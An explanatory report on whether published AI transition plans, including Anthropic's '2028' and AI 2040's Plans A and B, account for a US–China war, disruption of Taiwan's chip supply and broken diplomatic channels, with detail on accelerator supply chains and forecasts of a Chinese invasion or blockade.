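# Stable US–China Relations and Taiwan's Chip Supply as Premises of AI Plans

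## Why does Taiwan matter to plans for advanced AI?

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the southeast coast of China. The Chinese government claims it as Chinese territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan is also home to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures chips that other firms design. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including nearly all of those that train and run large AI systems. A fight over the island could set the United States, the leading AI power, against China, the second, and could stop the supply of new AI hardware to almost everyone.

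Both possibilities matter for AI transition plans, which are published proposals for getting from today's AI to far more capable AI with an acceptable outcome. Some of these plans aim to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China, while others would have the two governments agree on limits. AI companies have also written plans, which set out the tests and safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. Any of these plans may take years to carry out, and during that time it will depend on outside conditions that it may not mention.

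### Three premises

The peace premise is that the United States and China do not fight a major war while the plan runs. The supply premise is that advanced chips keep flowing from Taiwan. The channel premise is that the two governments can still negotiate and communicate in a crisis.

Each of the three can fail alone, though an invasion of Taiwan might well break them all within days. Chip supply can be threatened without any clash between the United States and China. In 2026 the war in Iran halted production in Qatar, which supplies 34% of the world's helium, a gas that chip factories need. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) counts that shortage among several such threats to Taiwan's chip output, alongside natural disasters and pandemics. Diplomatic and military channels can also close in peacetime. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives,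 visited Taipei, the Chinese government canceled talks between military commanders and suspended several other dialogues, while Taiwan kept exporting chips as before.

It is harder to picture a war between the United States and China in which Taiwan's chip exports and talks between the two governments both continue. A naval war that began over a reef in the South China Sea might spare Taiwan's ports and airports, and the two governments might keep talking throughout. The talks, at least, would have a precedent. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and the two sides negotiated an armistice during the last two years of the war.

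### Taiwan's status and American policy

Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945. The Republic of China, at that time the government of all China, then took over the island, and its leaders retreated there in 1949 after losing a civil war to the Communists, who founded the People's Republic of China on the mainland. The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan but regards it as a province of China. Taiwan still uses the name Republic of China and has its own elected government, army and currency. Only about a dozen states recognize it, and the People's Republic has held China's seat at the United Nations since 1971.

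A Chinese law of 2005 authorizes "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification run out, and it leaves China's leadership to decide when they have. When Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Chinese state media reported that Xi had called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations" and had warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, which recounts the meeting, argues that chips have little to do with China's claim to the island. The claim is far older than large language models. Chinese regulators are also considering a proposal to stop firms such as Huawei and Alibaba from using TSMC and other overseas chipmakers at all, which would make little sense if China wanted Taiwan for its factories.

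The United States moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, a verb American diplomats chose because it stops short of agreement. The Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed the same year, commits the United States to sell Taiwan defensive weapons and to maintain its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. The Act does not oblige American forces to fight, and presidents have mostly declined to say whether they would, a policy called strategic ambiguity. It is meant to make the Chinese government fear that the United States would intervene, and to make Taiwan's leaders doubt it enough that they do not declare independence. Joe Biden said several times as president that American forces would defend Taiwan, and each time US officials said the policy had not changed.

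China could attack Taiwan without going to war with the United States. If American forces stayed out, an AI plan's premise of peace between the two countries would still hold, even if the invasion cut off Taiwan's chip supply. Nobody can know in advance whether the United States would intervene, perhaps not even the president who would have to decide.

### From quarantine to invasion

"Taiwan contingency" is the usual term for any Chinese use of force or coercion against the island. The mildest of the standard scenarios is a quarantine, in which Chinese coast guard or police vessels stop and inspect some of the ships bound for Taiwan, perhaps after diverting them to a mainland port. Because the Chinese government regards Taiwan as its own territory, it can present this as customs enforcement rather than an act of war. It can also tighten or relax the inspections from week to week, leaving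 other governments to decide whether the situation calls for a response.

A blockade is the military closure of sea and air routes to the island. International law treats it as an act of war, and a navy that declares one has to be ready to fire on ships and aircraft that ignore it. Finished chips are small and valuable and leave Taiwan mainly by air, on flights that a blockade would stop. A quarantine of shipping might not affect these exports directly, although it could limit the fuel and materials that the factories need.

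The next level of escalation is seizing outlying islands. Taiwan governs Kinmen and Matsu, which lie within sight of the Chinese coast, and Pratas, a small outpost in the South China Sea. Taking one of them would be an unmistakable use of force, but it would not damage any chip factories. Missile strikes on Taiwan itself might target air bases, ports or power stations, either to force the government into talks or to prepare for a landing. The highest level is invasion, in which Chinese troops cross the strait, about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, and try to occupy the island.

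Taiwan's chip factories would be in danger from both sides if China invaded. *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) describes American contingency plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers, and an argument in a US Army journal for bombing the factories to keep them out of Chinese hands. It also cites 2024 reports that ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns on chips, can disable those machines remotely.

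The ladder ranks contingencies by how much force China uses, which is a poor predictor of how many chips would be lost. A long blockade could deprive the AI industry of far more chips than the capture of Kinmen would. China could also skip steps or take several at once.

### How an AI accelerator gets made

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the huge volumes of simple arithmetic that neural networks require. Nvidia's B300, the main processor in the company's GB300 systems, starts as a set of design files that Nvidia's engineers produce in the United States. AMD, Google and Amazon design competing accelerators, with help from firms such as Broadcom and Marvell, and OpenAI has worked with Broadcom on a chip of its own.

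Nvidia owns no fabs, the factories that make chips, so it sends the design to TSMC. A fab builds the circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer, a disc 30 centimeters across. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines. Chipmaking also uses gallium and germanium. Chinese companies supply almost all of the world's stock of both, as the Stimson Center points out, and the Chinese government has already restricted their export. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that one wafer of the B300's generation costs about $18,500 and yields dozens of usable dies, the bare pieces of silicon that hold the circuits. Chipmakers label their generations in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer, denser processes. The B300 belongs to TSMC's 5-nanometer family, while AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation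 chip use 3-nanometer dies.

A processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting for data if it relied on ordinary memory. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. HBM production is centered in South Korea, home of SK Hynix and Samsung. The third supplier is the American firm Micron, which estimates that the HBM market grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

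Advanced packaging joins an accelerator's processor dies and its stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into one unit. Virtually all high-end accelerators go through a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which mounts the dies and HBM side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring and then fixes the assembly to a base. This step can't begin until the memory arrives, and a failure can ruin everything already attached. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan. ASE, also Taiwanese, and Amkor, an American company with a large site in South Korea, do some of the packaging and testing. Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator enters packaging about eight weeks before it is sold.

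Packaging is why having a fab in America does not yet give the country its own chip supply chain. In July 2026, TSMC's Arizona plant produced its first processors for the GB300. According to Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, they were then flown to Taiwan for packaging. Earlier that month, James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, had also found that Nvidia chips made in Arizona went to Taiwan for packaging.

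The last step is server assembly, in which workers mount the finished accelerators on boards with other processors, networking and cooling equipment, and build the boards into racks for data centers. The main firms are again Taiwanese, including Foxconn, Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec, but much of the work happens outside Taiwan. In *Taiwan at the Core*, Tung (2026) expects several of these firms to move server production from the US–Mexico border region to Texas. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply partners in Taiwan across all types of components, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

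### How much of the world's output is in Taiwan?

The widely quoted figure of 90% for leading-edge chip fabrication is used for both TSMC's share and Taiwan's. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, writes that TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips. The US Department of Commerce used the same number in April 2024, as News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips* (2026) recounts. The Stimson Center gives the figure for the island, with about 90% of advanced logic chips "physically made in Taiwan." The two shares cannot be quite equal, because TSMC now makes some of its advanced chips in Arizona.

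Taiwan today probably has roughly 80% to 90% of the world's capacity to make chips at 5 nanometers and below. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's plants worldwide hold between 85% and 95% of that capacity, and SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reports that over 90% of TSMC's total capacity is in Taiwan. Multiplying 90% by 90% gives 81%, but the true figure is probably higher because several of TSMC's overseas plants make only older kinds of chip. AI hardware depends on TSMC even more heavily. The Taipei Times (2026) cites a report that attributes nearly all of the world's AI computing power to TSMC, with a small contribution from Huawei in China.

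Other estimates of Taiwan's share are lower, mostly because they cover a wider class of chips or a later date. Tung, who is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and so has an interest in presenting the island as important, cites several. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute expects the island to hold 61% of world capacity at 6 nanometers and below in 2029, compared with 16% for the United States and 11% for South Korea. That estimate assumes companies will meet their announced construction schedules, but Intel and Samsung have already fallen behind on some of theirs. The market research firm TrendForce forecasts 56% in 2030, down from 68% in 2021, but its figures cover everything at 16 nanometers and below, including chips several generations older than any current accelerator.

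Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) reports that TSMC took 69.9% of all contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and News Made Clear cites another research firm's figure of 75% for the third quarter of 2026. These revenue shares are of little use for judging what AI developers would lose, because they cover old and new chips alike and reflect TSMC's high prices as well as its volume.

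The evidence on advanced packaging is thinner because TSMC does not publish its capacity. Domino Theory credits the company with 90% of the industry's advanced packaging. TrendForce's estimates imply about 70%, since TSMC could reach 120,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026 and outside packaging firms could add 50,000 to 60,000. Taiwan's share is probably higher than TSMC's, because nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS lines still seem to be on the island and ASE has plants there too. Intel offers alternative packaging methods from New Mexico and Malaysia, and TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to expand packaging in the United States, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reports. But TVBS, a Taiwanese broadcaster, suggests that TSMC's planned packaging complex in Arizona may not produce much until late 2028.

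Taiwan's share of packaging is therefore the less certain of the two, and possibly the smaller, but it may still matter more to AI. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into products such as phones and PCs. If fabs lost part of their output, chipmakers could in principle give AI a larger share of what remained. Packaging has no comparable non-AI share to redirect, and in June 2026, with Taiwan at peace and its ports open, CoWoS supply was already about 20% short of demand.

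## What do published AI plans say about war, chip supply and diplomacy?

An AI plan can deal with the premises of peace, chip supply and working diplomatic channels in four ways. It can state a premise as a condition, for example that the plan works only while Taiwan keeps exporting chips. It can treat the premise's failure as an event and explain what should happen next. It can mention the danger without planning for it. Or it can leave the premise out, and only this would support the suspicion that AI plans assume a stable world without saying so.

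This section tests that suspicion against five plans. They are a convenience sample of proposals that deal with the rivalry between the United States and China, so the counts below can't show how common silence is among AI plans in general. The sample leaves out several well-known plans, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out tests for their own models.

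Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published one of the five plans, the policy paper *2028*, in May 2026. It describes two scenarios for the year 2028. In the one Anthropic wants, the United States and its allies lead China in AI by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese developers have almost caught up.

*AI 2040*, which the US nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026, describes two more plans. In its story, superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) would otherwise arrive around 2030, but governments delay it until 2040. The story splits in 2029. Under Plan A, which the authors recommend, the American and Chinese governments strike a verified deal to slow AI development. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI program and uses the time it gains to work on safety.

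*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) covers the security problems a US government program to build superintelligence would face. The last of the five plans proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

### War

Neither of Anthropic's scenarios contains a war, but Anthropic does discuss military power. It says the Chinese military is buying DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and it warns that a government could field a new AI capability within weeks. In the favorable scenario, America's lead in AI is "a powerful deterrent to aggression." In the unfavorable one, Chinese military hackers have gained access to critical infrastructure in most of the world, but the two powers are still competing for chips and customers.

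The paper directly mentions peace only once, in the sentence "We hope for peaceful relations between China and the world." This comes right after a statement of respect for the Chinese people and reads as reassurance. Elsewhere, Anthropic writes that the favorable scenario "can be achieved if policymakers act now" to tighten controls on advanced chips, stop Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models, and speed up the adoption of AI in democracies. It doesn't include peace among these conditions, though a war in 2027 would leave the world in neither of the paper's two scenarios.

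War gets more attention in *AI 2040*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the nonprofit's executive director, counts a third world war among the five big problems that a race to superintelligence would create, because the balance of power could swing toward whichever country got there first. In Plan B, as Hamamoto (2026) recounts in *What Is AI 2040?*, the American president announces a coalition and tells other countries that those who stay out will become adversaries. Cyberattacks give way to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president is under pressure to choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating toward war. *AI 2040* rates the risk of war under Plan B as high. Even if the United States carried out Plan B well, *AI 2040* would rank it below both Plan A and Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier AI development.

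The Plan B story stops before readers learn what the president chooses. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a commenter who appears to be one of its authors explained that the alternatives to Plan A got less detail and an ambiguous ending. The Plan B story therefore includes a clear warning about war but no account of how the AI program would continue if one broke out.

MAIM is a proposal for avoiding war. Its proponents expect each state to refrain from rushing for dominance because rivals would sabotage the attempt. They hope this threat will keep competition over AI from escalating into mass killing.

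### Wars that start for other reasons

In all of these plans, the feared war would grow out of the contest over AI. Baram Sosis, in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, notes that some AI forecasters also leave out conflict between the United States and China, and most of the rest make it a conflict about AI. Sosis sees a decent chance that China will instead move against Taiwan before either government is "AGI-pilled," forum slang for being convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming and will matter more than almost anything else. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

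In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an earlier forecast by much of the *AI 2040* team, Chinese leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan, but, as Sosis points out, only in response to America's advantage in computing power. Sosis also cites a scenario in which China blockades the island as late as 2034, after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development. *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* puts the invasion in late 2026. There too it follows from a shortage of computing power, as Chinese developers who rely on older or smuggled chips fall behind a fictional American company.

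The observation rests on a handful of scenarios, not a survey of the field. Sosis disclaims any expertise on China, but the observation is about what AI forecasters write, which can be checked without that expertise.

A plan can look safer than it is if every war it describes starts because one side fears losing the AI race. A deal that slows the race will then seem to remove the danger of war, but it would do little about a crisis that began with a Taiwanese election or a collision between a coast guard vessel and a fishing boat.

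Sosis thinks the habit was reasonable when many forecasters expected AI progress to take off around 2027, because that left little time for an unrelated war. Some of those forecasters now give median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s. Plans are exposed to the risk of war for even longer. Under Plan A, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029 and must keep the peace until at least 2040.

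Readers of *AI 2040* don't seem to have raised the risk of a war over Taiwan or an interruption in the supply of chips. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarized the critical responses as one big objection, that superintelligence isn't coming soon, and ten others, including that neither government would ever agree, that the pace is wrong, and that the economic projections are far too optimistic. None of them concerns either risk. The closest criticism came from Richard Ngo, who had critiqued the scenario before it was finished. He questioned the emphasis on a race with China and, by Mowshowitz's account, expected other disruptions.

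### Chip supply

Anthropic's paper credits America's lead partly to the inventiveness of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Samsung and ASML, and lists Taiwan among the democracies where these companies operate. It doesn't consider a blockade or any other interruption to chip supply. In its favorable scenario, American and allied chipmaking capacity keeps growing.

Anthropic's paper discusses smuggling, the use of data centers in Southeast Asia and the servicing of chipmaking machines as factors that could raise or lower the computing power available to China. It doesn't consider that the United States might lose its own chip supply, though some of its figures depend on that supply continuing. For example, it cites an analysis of company roadmaps which found that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, but the 2% figure holds only if Taiwan's factories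 run normally throughout 2027.

*America's Superintelligence Project* is more open about the weakness. It warns that China could compromise the data center components it manufactures, and says that moving such supply chains to the United States "will take years – time we may not have." It then extends the concern to chip fabrication and packaging, "largely done in Taiwan." New fabs in America would not be enough without packaging. The passage is about espionage and sabotage, though, and a blockade would need a different remedy.

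MAIM's proponents deserve more credit here because they propose a response if the supply premise fails. They warn that any government whose only source of crucial chips is Taiwan could suffer severe disruption as tensions rise, and they want countries to build chip factories at home, though how long that would take is open to debate.

Taiwan matters to Plan A because its chip factories are easy to find. The deal requires each side to know where the other's AI chips are, and *AI 2040* notes that new ones come from a small number of fabs, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. Scott Alexander contributed to the scenario but speaks only for himself in his essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He writes that the relevant companies and factories are all in the United States, China "or client states kept on very short leashes," and that the two governments can simply tell them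 to sell only to licensed customers.

That phrase leaves out the dispute that makes Taiwan dangerous. Alexander expects both countries to send auditors to the chip factories. Chinese auditors would need permission to enter a TSMC fab, and Beijing does not accept that the government in Taipei has the authority to give it. Perhaps diplomats could find a formula like the one that lets Taiwan compete in the Olympics as "Chinese Taipei." But they would have to negotiate it, and the Taiwanese government would have its own demands.

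Friedman makes a broader version of this complaint in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Friedman argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have leverage over the chip supply and would use it to bargain for security guarantees, access to technology and exemptions from the rules. *AI 2040*, Friedman says, treats them as "peripheral complications." Hamamoto offers some incidental support. Hamamoto searched the scenario's 90 pages for Japan, a major supplier of chipmaking equipment, and found it only once, in a coalition of middle powers that lobbies for a deal.

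### Talks with China

Diplomacy gets the fullest treatment of the three premises, because Plan A cannot start without it. Alexander calls the joint regulatory regime with China the "linchpin" of the plan. In the story, the American president proposes cooperation in 2029 and the Chinese government accepts. Companies then declare their purchases and sales of AI chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other's data centers. The story makes clear that the plan depends on the two governments being able to negotiate.

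Its authors also think the deal might not last. One of the scenario's supplements is titled "Deal Decline," and Friedman reports that they put the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. Friedman treats the number as an admission that the plan rests on a political transformation they can't justify. Sosis wants forecasters who leave war out of their models to give this kind of estimate.

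The plans include two main responses to the possible collapse of an AI deal. One is to finish the essential work first. Alexander describes the end of the deal as the biggest risk of moving too slowly, and cites two precedents. Russia suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Alexander concludes that governments should aim to get what they want from an AI deal within a decade or two.

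The New START precedent is closer to the Taiwan problem than Alexander acknowledges. A war over territory ended inspections under a treaty that had worked for years, even though the war had nothing to do with how many warheads either side had deployed. A Taiwan crisis could end data center inspections in the same way.

Plan A's other answer is to make progress reversible. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them or force their destruction if the deal ended. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Neither side would then enter a renewed race with all the computing power it had added during the truce, and the losses would be in hardware instead of lives. This is the closest Plan A comes to addressing war, and it addresses only a war over AI.

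*AI 2040* also describes a case in which open communication isn't enough to secure an agreement. Under Plan C, in which the leading American lab gives up some of its lead for the sake of safety, the president spends a year talking to company executives, the Chinese government and others. The talks fail because China insists on checking American compliance for itself and the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centers.

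The other two plans that discuss diplomatic channels depend on them much less. Under Plan B, foreign governments ask how they can verify American compliance with the rules and get no satisfying answer. Anthropic supports dialogue about safety with AI experts in China "when possible," and thinks it is most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. If the dialogue stopped, the paper's three central policies could still go ahead. Some of the benefits would shrink, however, because in the favorable scenario Washington uses its lead as leverage to negotiate for Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

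### The counts

In the table, "named" means that a plan mentions the danger, and "answered" means that it also proposes a response. "Not needed" means that the plan's central measures could work without the premise.

| Plan | Premise | Code | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Peace | Silent | A hope for peaceful relations; no war in either scenario |
| Anthropic | Supply | Silent | Taiwan and TSMC appear only as sources of the American lead |
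| Anthropic | Channel | Not needed | Safety dialogue "when possible" |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Peace | Named | Data centers abroad, so that a collapse of the deal destroys hardware and not people |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Channel | Condition, and answered | A US–China deal is the foundation; the authors plan for its collapse |
| AI Futures Project, Plan B | Peace | Named | High risk of war; the story ends before the president decides |
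| AI Futures Project, Plan B | Channel | Not needed | The United States acts without China's agreement |
| *America's Superintelligence Project* | Supply | Named | Fabrication and packaging "largely done in Taiwan" |
| MAIM | Peace | Named | Deterrence as a way to prevent escalation |
| MAIM | Supply | Answered | A warning about dependence on Taiwan; chip factories at home |

This section codes ten of the fifteen possible pairings of five plans with three premises. The plan does not mention the premise in two of these pairs, names it in four, answers it in two and does not need it in two. Plan A's dependence on talks is the only premise that also counts as a stated condition.

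The other five pairs stay open because, while one sentence is enough to show that a plan addresses Taiwan, showing that it doesn't requires a search of every page and supplement. *AI 2040* has more than a dozen supplements, including one called "Plan A Assumptions." For the same reason, "named" is a minimum, since a plan may go further elsewhere. Only Anthropic's paper, which is short and self-contained, is coded "silent."

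This evidence doesn't support the claim that AI plans assume stability silently, since both "silent" codes belong to one paper. But the plans cover some premises much better than others, and they cover peace worst. Of the four plans with a code for peace, three only name the danger of war, and the measures behind those codes are meant to prevent a war from starting. The best-covered premise is the one a plan can't avoid addressing, such as the deal in Plan A.

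### Silent premises and limits of scope

Omitting a subject doesn't always mean assuming something about it, because authors can set it aside on purpose. Anthropic does this with resilience, one of its four "fronts" of competition, which it defines as whether a country can stay politically stable while AI transforms its economy. Anthropic states that resilience will be important but that the paper won't focus on it. The paper includes no such statement about war or Taiwan, so it has an unstated premise about each.

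Still, the paper has a fair defense. Anthropic is arguing for particular policies, and policy writers usually hold the rest of the world constant without saying so. The paper also covers a short period, from May 2026 to some point in 2028. Sosis makes the same allowance for forecasters who once expected AI to take off in 2027.

*AI 2040* calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, and its authors' estimates of the chance that it happens range from 3% to 15%. Alexander stipulates that the American government makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves as they plausibly would, including trying to thwart the United States when they have reason to.

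Hamamoto's summary of the main chapters, which cover 2027 to 2040, includes no war over Taiwan. Under that rule, American restraint could count as one of the stipulated good choices, but Chinese restraint can't, because Chinese leaders are supposed to behave realistically. Although the document is presented as a recommendation, it therefore includes a forecast that China won't attack Taiwan for more than a decade.

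Sosis would let forecasters leave out shocks like war as long as they clearly flag the omission and, if the chance is significant, estimate how likely the shock is. *AI 2040* does this for the collapse of its deal. Anthropic could have flagged its omission with one sentence about Taiwan, like the one it wrote about resilience.

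## How likely is a conflict before advanced AI arrives?

Recent public forecasts give a 10% to 22% chance that China invades Taiwan by about the end of 2027. Forecasters consider a blockade more likely than an invasion, and US intelligence agencies expect no invasion in 2027. How much the risk of conflict threatens an AI plan depends on how many years of peace the plan needs, since a small yearly risk becomes a large one over a decade. It also depends on whether the AI race makes China more willing to attack.

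### Invasion, blockade and lesser clashes

On the forecasting site Metaculus, casens (2022) asked *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* According to a discussion on the betting site Manifold that Mantic reproduces, an invasion counts only if at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel deploy to Taiwan to bring the main island under Beijing's rule. Missile strikes without a landing would not count and, on a plain reading, neither would the capture of Kinmen.

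A separate Metaculus question covers a full-scale blockade. A market on Polymarket, where people bet real money, covers lesser clashes. Under the rules listed by Struct, it pays out if the Chinese and Taiwanese militaries use force against each other before the end of 2026, for example by exchanging gunfire. Warning shots and missiles that land in territorial waters don't count. A quarantine that lasted for months without a shot fired wouldn't count under any of these questions.

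The table below gives the main estimates. The Polymarket price comes from Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* and dates from about July 2026. The Manifold prices come from Baram Sosis's essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. A commenter on Manifold cited the estimate from Sentinel, a team of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes.

| Event | Deadline | Chance | Forecasters |
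|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 2028 | 10% | Metaculus, November 2025 (casens) |
| Invasion | End of 2027 | 13% | Polymarket (Orrery) |
| Invasion | End of 2027 | 22% | Manifold (Sosis) |
| Invasion | Before 2030 | 37% | Manifold (Sosis) |
| Attempted invasion | 2030 | 43% | Sentinel (Mantic) |
| Full-scale blockade | Before 2030 | 40% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Full-scale blockade | Before 2035 | 70% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
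| China controls at least half of Taiwan | Before 2030 | 13% | Metaculus, November 2025 |

Metaculus forecasters considered a blockade of Taiwan before 2030 about three times as likely as Chinese control over half the island. They seem to expect that most blockades would not lead to conquest, or at least not quickly.

These forecasts are only moderately trustworthy. Only 90 people had answered the blockade question, compared with 886 for the invasion question, and both forecasts are a year old. Even Sentinel's practiced forecasters disagreed widely, with estimates from 20% to 70%. Manifold uses play money, and Sosis thought its 22% was a bit high and bet accordingly.

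Polymarket traders bet real money, but that doesn't guarantee an accurate price either. Suppose a trader believes the true chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 is 5%. At a market price of 13%, a bet against invasion costs 87 cents and pays a dollar if China doesn't invade. The expected profit is about 9% over some 17 months, or around 6% a year. That is a small return for tying up money in a bet, so the price could stay several points too high without anyone correcting it.

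### What "2027" means

The year 2027 is the centenary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The date entered the American debate in 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the Pacific, testified to the Senate about when China might be able to seize Taiwan. In February 2023 William Burns, then CIA director, said that Xi Jinping had told the PLA "to be ready by 2027 to conduct a successful invasion."

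An order to be ready by 2027 leaves open whether to attack, though many people took the year as a date for war. The Chinese government has never publicly confirmed giving such an order. At a conference in December 2026, the defense reporter Altman (2026) found that Admiral Sam Paparo, the current Pacific commander, avoids treating 2027 as a "go by date" (*China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*).

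In their latest annual threat assessment, from March 2026, the US intelligence agencies wrote that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in ..." and have no "fixed timeline" for unification (quoted in Reuters, 2026). They also judged that Chinese officials recognize an invasion "would be extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure" (quoted in Liang, 2026, *U.S. Intelligence*). On the day the assessment was released, the director of national intelligence told senators that China was still developing the ability to seize Taiwan by force but probably preferred to prepare for an eventual peaceful unification (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*).

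ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) is of limited use for a ten-year plan because it deals mainly with threats over the following year. A more recent Straits Times report, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), covers a slightly longer period. Its sources are two current US officials, one former official and another person familiar with the matter. They consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, because an anti-corruption campaign has delayed the PLA's preparations and because Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. They think Beijing may become more inclined to use force if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth consecutive term, and one official thinks the risk will rise in 2028.

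China specialists usually give their judgments in words instead of percentages, and most recent judgments are reassuring about the near term. Asia Society's *The Stakes* says the status quo will most likely continue through 2026. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* quotes the Economist Intelligence Unit, which in May 2026 still called an invasion unlikely and named possible American intervention as the biggest deterrent. It also quotes the analyst Amanda Hsiao, who concluded in March that the Chinese leadership had in effect put off an invasion for at least two years by purging its top commanders.

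The purges left the Central Military Commission, which runs the PLA, with only two active members, down from seven. One of the two is Xi. ICDS (2026) finds it unlikely that two men with so many other duties would launch an attack. But it also considers the possibility that Xi removed his most senior general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an immediate attack infeasible and preferred a target year of 2035. In that case, the purge would have removed an obstacle to war.

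China's military activity around Taiwan hasn't slowed. Paparo described China's 2026 training as the largest the US military has seen, and said that in 18 months the PLA had added more than 30 warships, 200 fighter aircraft and 800 ballistic missiles. The increase in activity that October and November drew alarmed headlines. According to *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (Yang, 2026), it was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise.

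All this evidence is about invasion, but the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, sees Beijing developing ways to get what it wants without one. Its annual report of November 2026 warns that China is building the capacity to blockade or quarantine Taiwan, and that either could disrupt the world's supply of chips, according to 張 (2026), in *美國會報告揭中國正結合多重手段加大對台灣施壓「恐擾亂全球半導體供應」*. The commissioners also think the next 24 months could affect relations across the strait for years, according to 沈 (2026), in *美國會報告示警！北京把九合一當「試金石」若失算恐升級封鎖台灣*.

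### From a yearly risk to the risk over a whole plan

Suppose that in any given year the chance of a conflict is *h*. The chance of getting through one year without a conflict is then 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance of at least one conflict in *T* years is therefore

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

If *h* is 4%, the risk is about 12% over three years and 34% over ten. The 4% is illustrative, but it is consistent with the Metaculus estimate of 10% for an invasion by 2028, which implies a yearly risk of 3% to 5%, depending on whether "by 2028" includes that year. Polymarket's price implies about 9% a year, and Manifold's prices imply about 10% a year for 2028 and 2029. US officials would presumably choose a much lower figure for 2027.

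| Yearly risk | Over 3 years | Over 10 years | Over 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 12% |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 23% |
| 4% | 12% | 34% | 41% |
| 8% | 22% | 57% | 66% |
| 12% | 32% | 72% | 81% |

*AI 2040* puts superintelligence roughly three years away if nobody delays it, and 13 years away under Plan A. If the risk of a conflict is 4% a year, the extra decade raises the chance of one before superintelligence arrives from 12% to 41%.

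That isn't a decisive argument against waiting, since a plan can have other benefits that outweigh the risk, and a deal on AI might also make war less likely. But the deal would need to cut the yearly risk to just under 1% for 13 years to be no riskier than three years at 4%.

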